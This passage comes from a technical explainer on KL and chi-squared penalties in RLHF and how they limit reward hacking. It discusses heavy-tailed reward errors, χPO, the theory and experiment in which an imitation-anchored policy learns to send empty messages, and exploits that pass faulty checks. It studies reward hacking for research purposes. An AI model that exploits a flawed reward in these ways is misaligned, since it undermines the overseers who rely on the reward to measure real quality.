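exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

The true value V then has the same distribution under the optimal policy as it would if the reward had no error. Part of the divergence comes from selecting for error, but lowering β still improves V. Kwa and colleagues prove that this improvement can be arbitrarily large if V has no upper bound.

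Independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example of what can happen without it. In the example, V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V. Yet among outputs with extremely high proxy scores, V averages close to zero, because nearly all those scores come from large errors. They suggest that dependence between error and true value also explains the falling gold scores in the earlier experiments.

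Tests of two open reward models mostly suggested that their rewards have light tails. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards raised the score from about 0.33 to 2.24. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward, so exploiting it would be far from catastrophic. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and could have missed larger errors.

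Limiting the reward's range removes the heavy tail. If no score can exceed 1, raising an output's probability to 1% adds at most 0.01 to the average. However, a limit can also introduce an error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

### A chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence measures the wrong thing when the reward model comes from a fixed dataset. They use a coverage coefficient,

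C = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the average is over the trained policy's responses. C is 1 when the policy equals the reference and grows when the policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2.

C determines how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy. If the reference produced the responses in the training data, the model's mean squared error on such responses should be small. Its average absolute error on the new policy's responses is then at most

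√(C × mean squared error under the reference)

In the one-in-a-million example, the error is 1,000 on one output and zero elsewhere, so the mean squared error under the reference is 1. The policy that gives this output 1% of the time has C = 101, which limits its average error to 10.05. The actual average error is 10. The chi-squared divergence is 50, while the KL divergence is only 0.08.

χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty by changing one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Suppose a rare response, with a reference probability of one in a million, has a mistaken reward of 1, while all others score 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, raising its probability to 2.2%. With the added chi-squared penalty, it becomes only about nine times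 as likely.

With n comparisons, χPO is guaranteed to fall short of any other policy's true reward by at most an amount proportional to √(C*/n), where C* is the other policy's coverage coefficient. It therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses are well represented in the data. By contrast, Huang and colleagues explain that guarantees for methods such as DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could learn, even when a good, well-covered policy is available.

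They illustrate this with a safe answer that has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers, one good and one bad, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The good one has a reward of 1, and the bad one and all remaining responses have a reward of 0. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the comparisons. Nothing in the data then distinguishes them, and the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, at β = 0.05 the KL optimum gives the bad answer 96% of the time, while χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time.

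The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the implied rewards have a limited range, and that the language model can represent the optimum. The best β also depends on coverage, which the developer does not know. No guarantee of this kind can help the policy find an excellent response that the data do not cover.

A KL penalty can also provide good coverage if β is large enough. The optimal policy never multiplies a response's reference probability by more than exp(R/β), where R is the range of the learned reward, so C cannot exceed this bound. With R = 1, the bound is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The values of β common in practice are much lower, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

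Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's usual settings, in the first row, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates weak penalties and long training much better than DPO does. Some of this is expected, because the same β restrains the policy more under χPO. χPO still got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

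### References that imitate people

Developers often trust a reference because it imitates people, who would not do certain harmful things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to an imitation of people without staying close to the people themselves. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because its data cannot rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

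The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new kind of event occurs, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, this explanation fits the data as well as the true one. If it takes k more bits to describe, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^k, so after the event a policy can switch to this behaviour while adding at most about k × log 2 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. For 20 bits, that is about 14 nats.

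The policy incurs this penalty once, however long it continues to act. More data from people does not remove the problem either, because it only rules out events that have already happened. As data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly, so the safe limit on divergence hardly rises.

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat, with Mixtral, an open language model, as both the student and the reference. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference was strictly limited to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. The policy learned to send empty messages, and the student often sent them too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the permitted divergence was used to establish the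 silence, and each further empty message added little. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the original model's transcripts were rated better than those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time, and better than those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

A policy that always did something people do once in 22,000 conversations would diverge from them by 10 nats. The researchers doubt that teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so the policy was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. With the same limit on total divergence, the policy sent empty messages at least as often in longer episodes. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode, since the average per token can look reassuringly small.

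The experiment supports only part of the theory. It showed that the imitator still gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour, but not that high-reward strategies are simple in general. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the theorem does not establish how much probability a trained network gives to harmful behaviour in new situations.

One proposed remedy is a reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the reference gives it 0, and any finite limit on divergence rules it out. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the people.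 Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model, and the system might often ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure could make the exploitation worse. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, the total probability moved, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect imitation. The KL penalty at least rules out anything the reference never does.

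### When the reference avoids the flaw

By the ratio rule, if a faulty check gives a sound answer and an exploit the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the odds between them the same as under the reference. Suppose answer C in the running example is an exploit that passes the check. At low temperatures, the policy then exploits the check 10% of the time. The KL penalty helps if training without it would exploit the check more often than that, and hurts if training without it would have learned to avoid the exploit.

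*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found in controlled experiments that keeping the reference's proportions can be worse or better than training without a penalty. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the exploit's share of accepted answers to about 10 percentage points below its share under the reference, and accuracy reached 97.8%. A penalty with β = 0.3 restored the reference's share and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. In another setting, unpenalised training ended with only exploits and zero accuracy, so keeping the reference's proportions would have been far better.

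In practice, a penalty can also restrain a run that would otherwise go wrong, as in Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation experiments. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and OLMo, nevertheless omit it.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a penalised policy still maximises the mistaken reward, only over a smaller set of policies, and recommends correcting the reward. One way is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. With the earlier values of a and b, four rounds would raise the gain at 20 nats from 1.79 to 4.28. They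 did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d.
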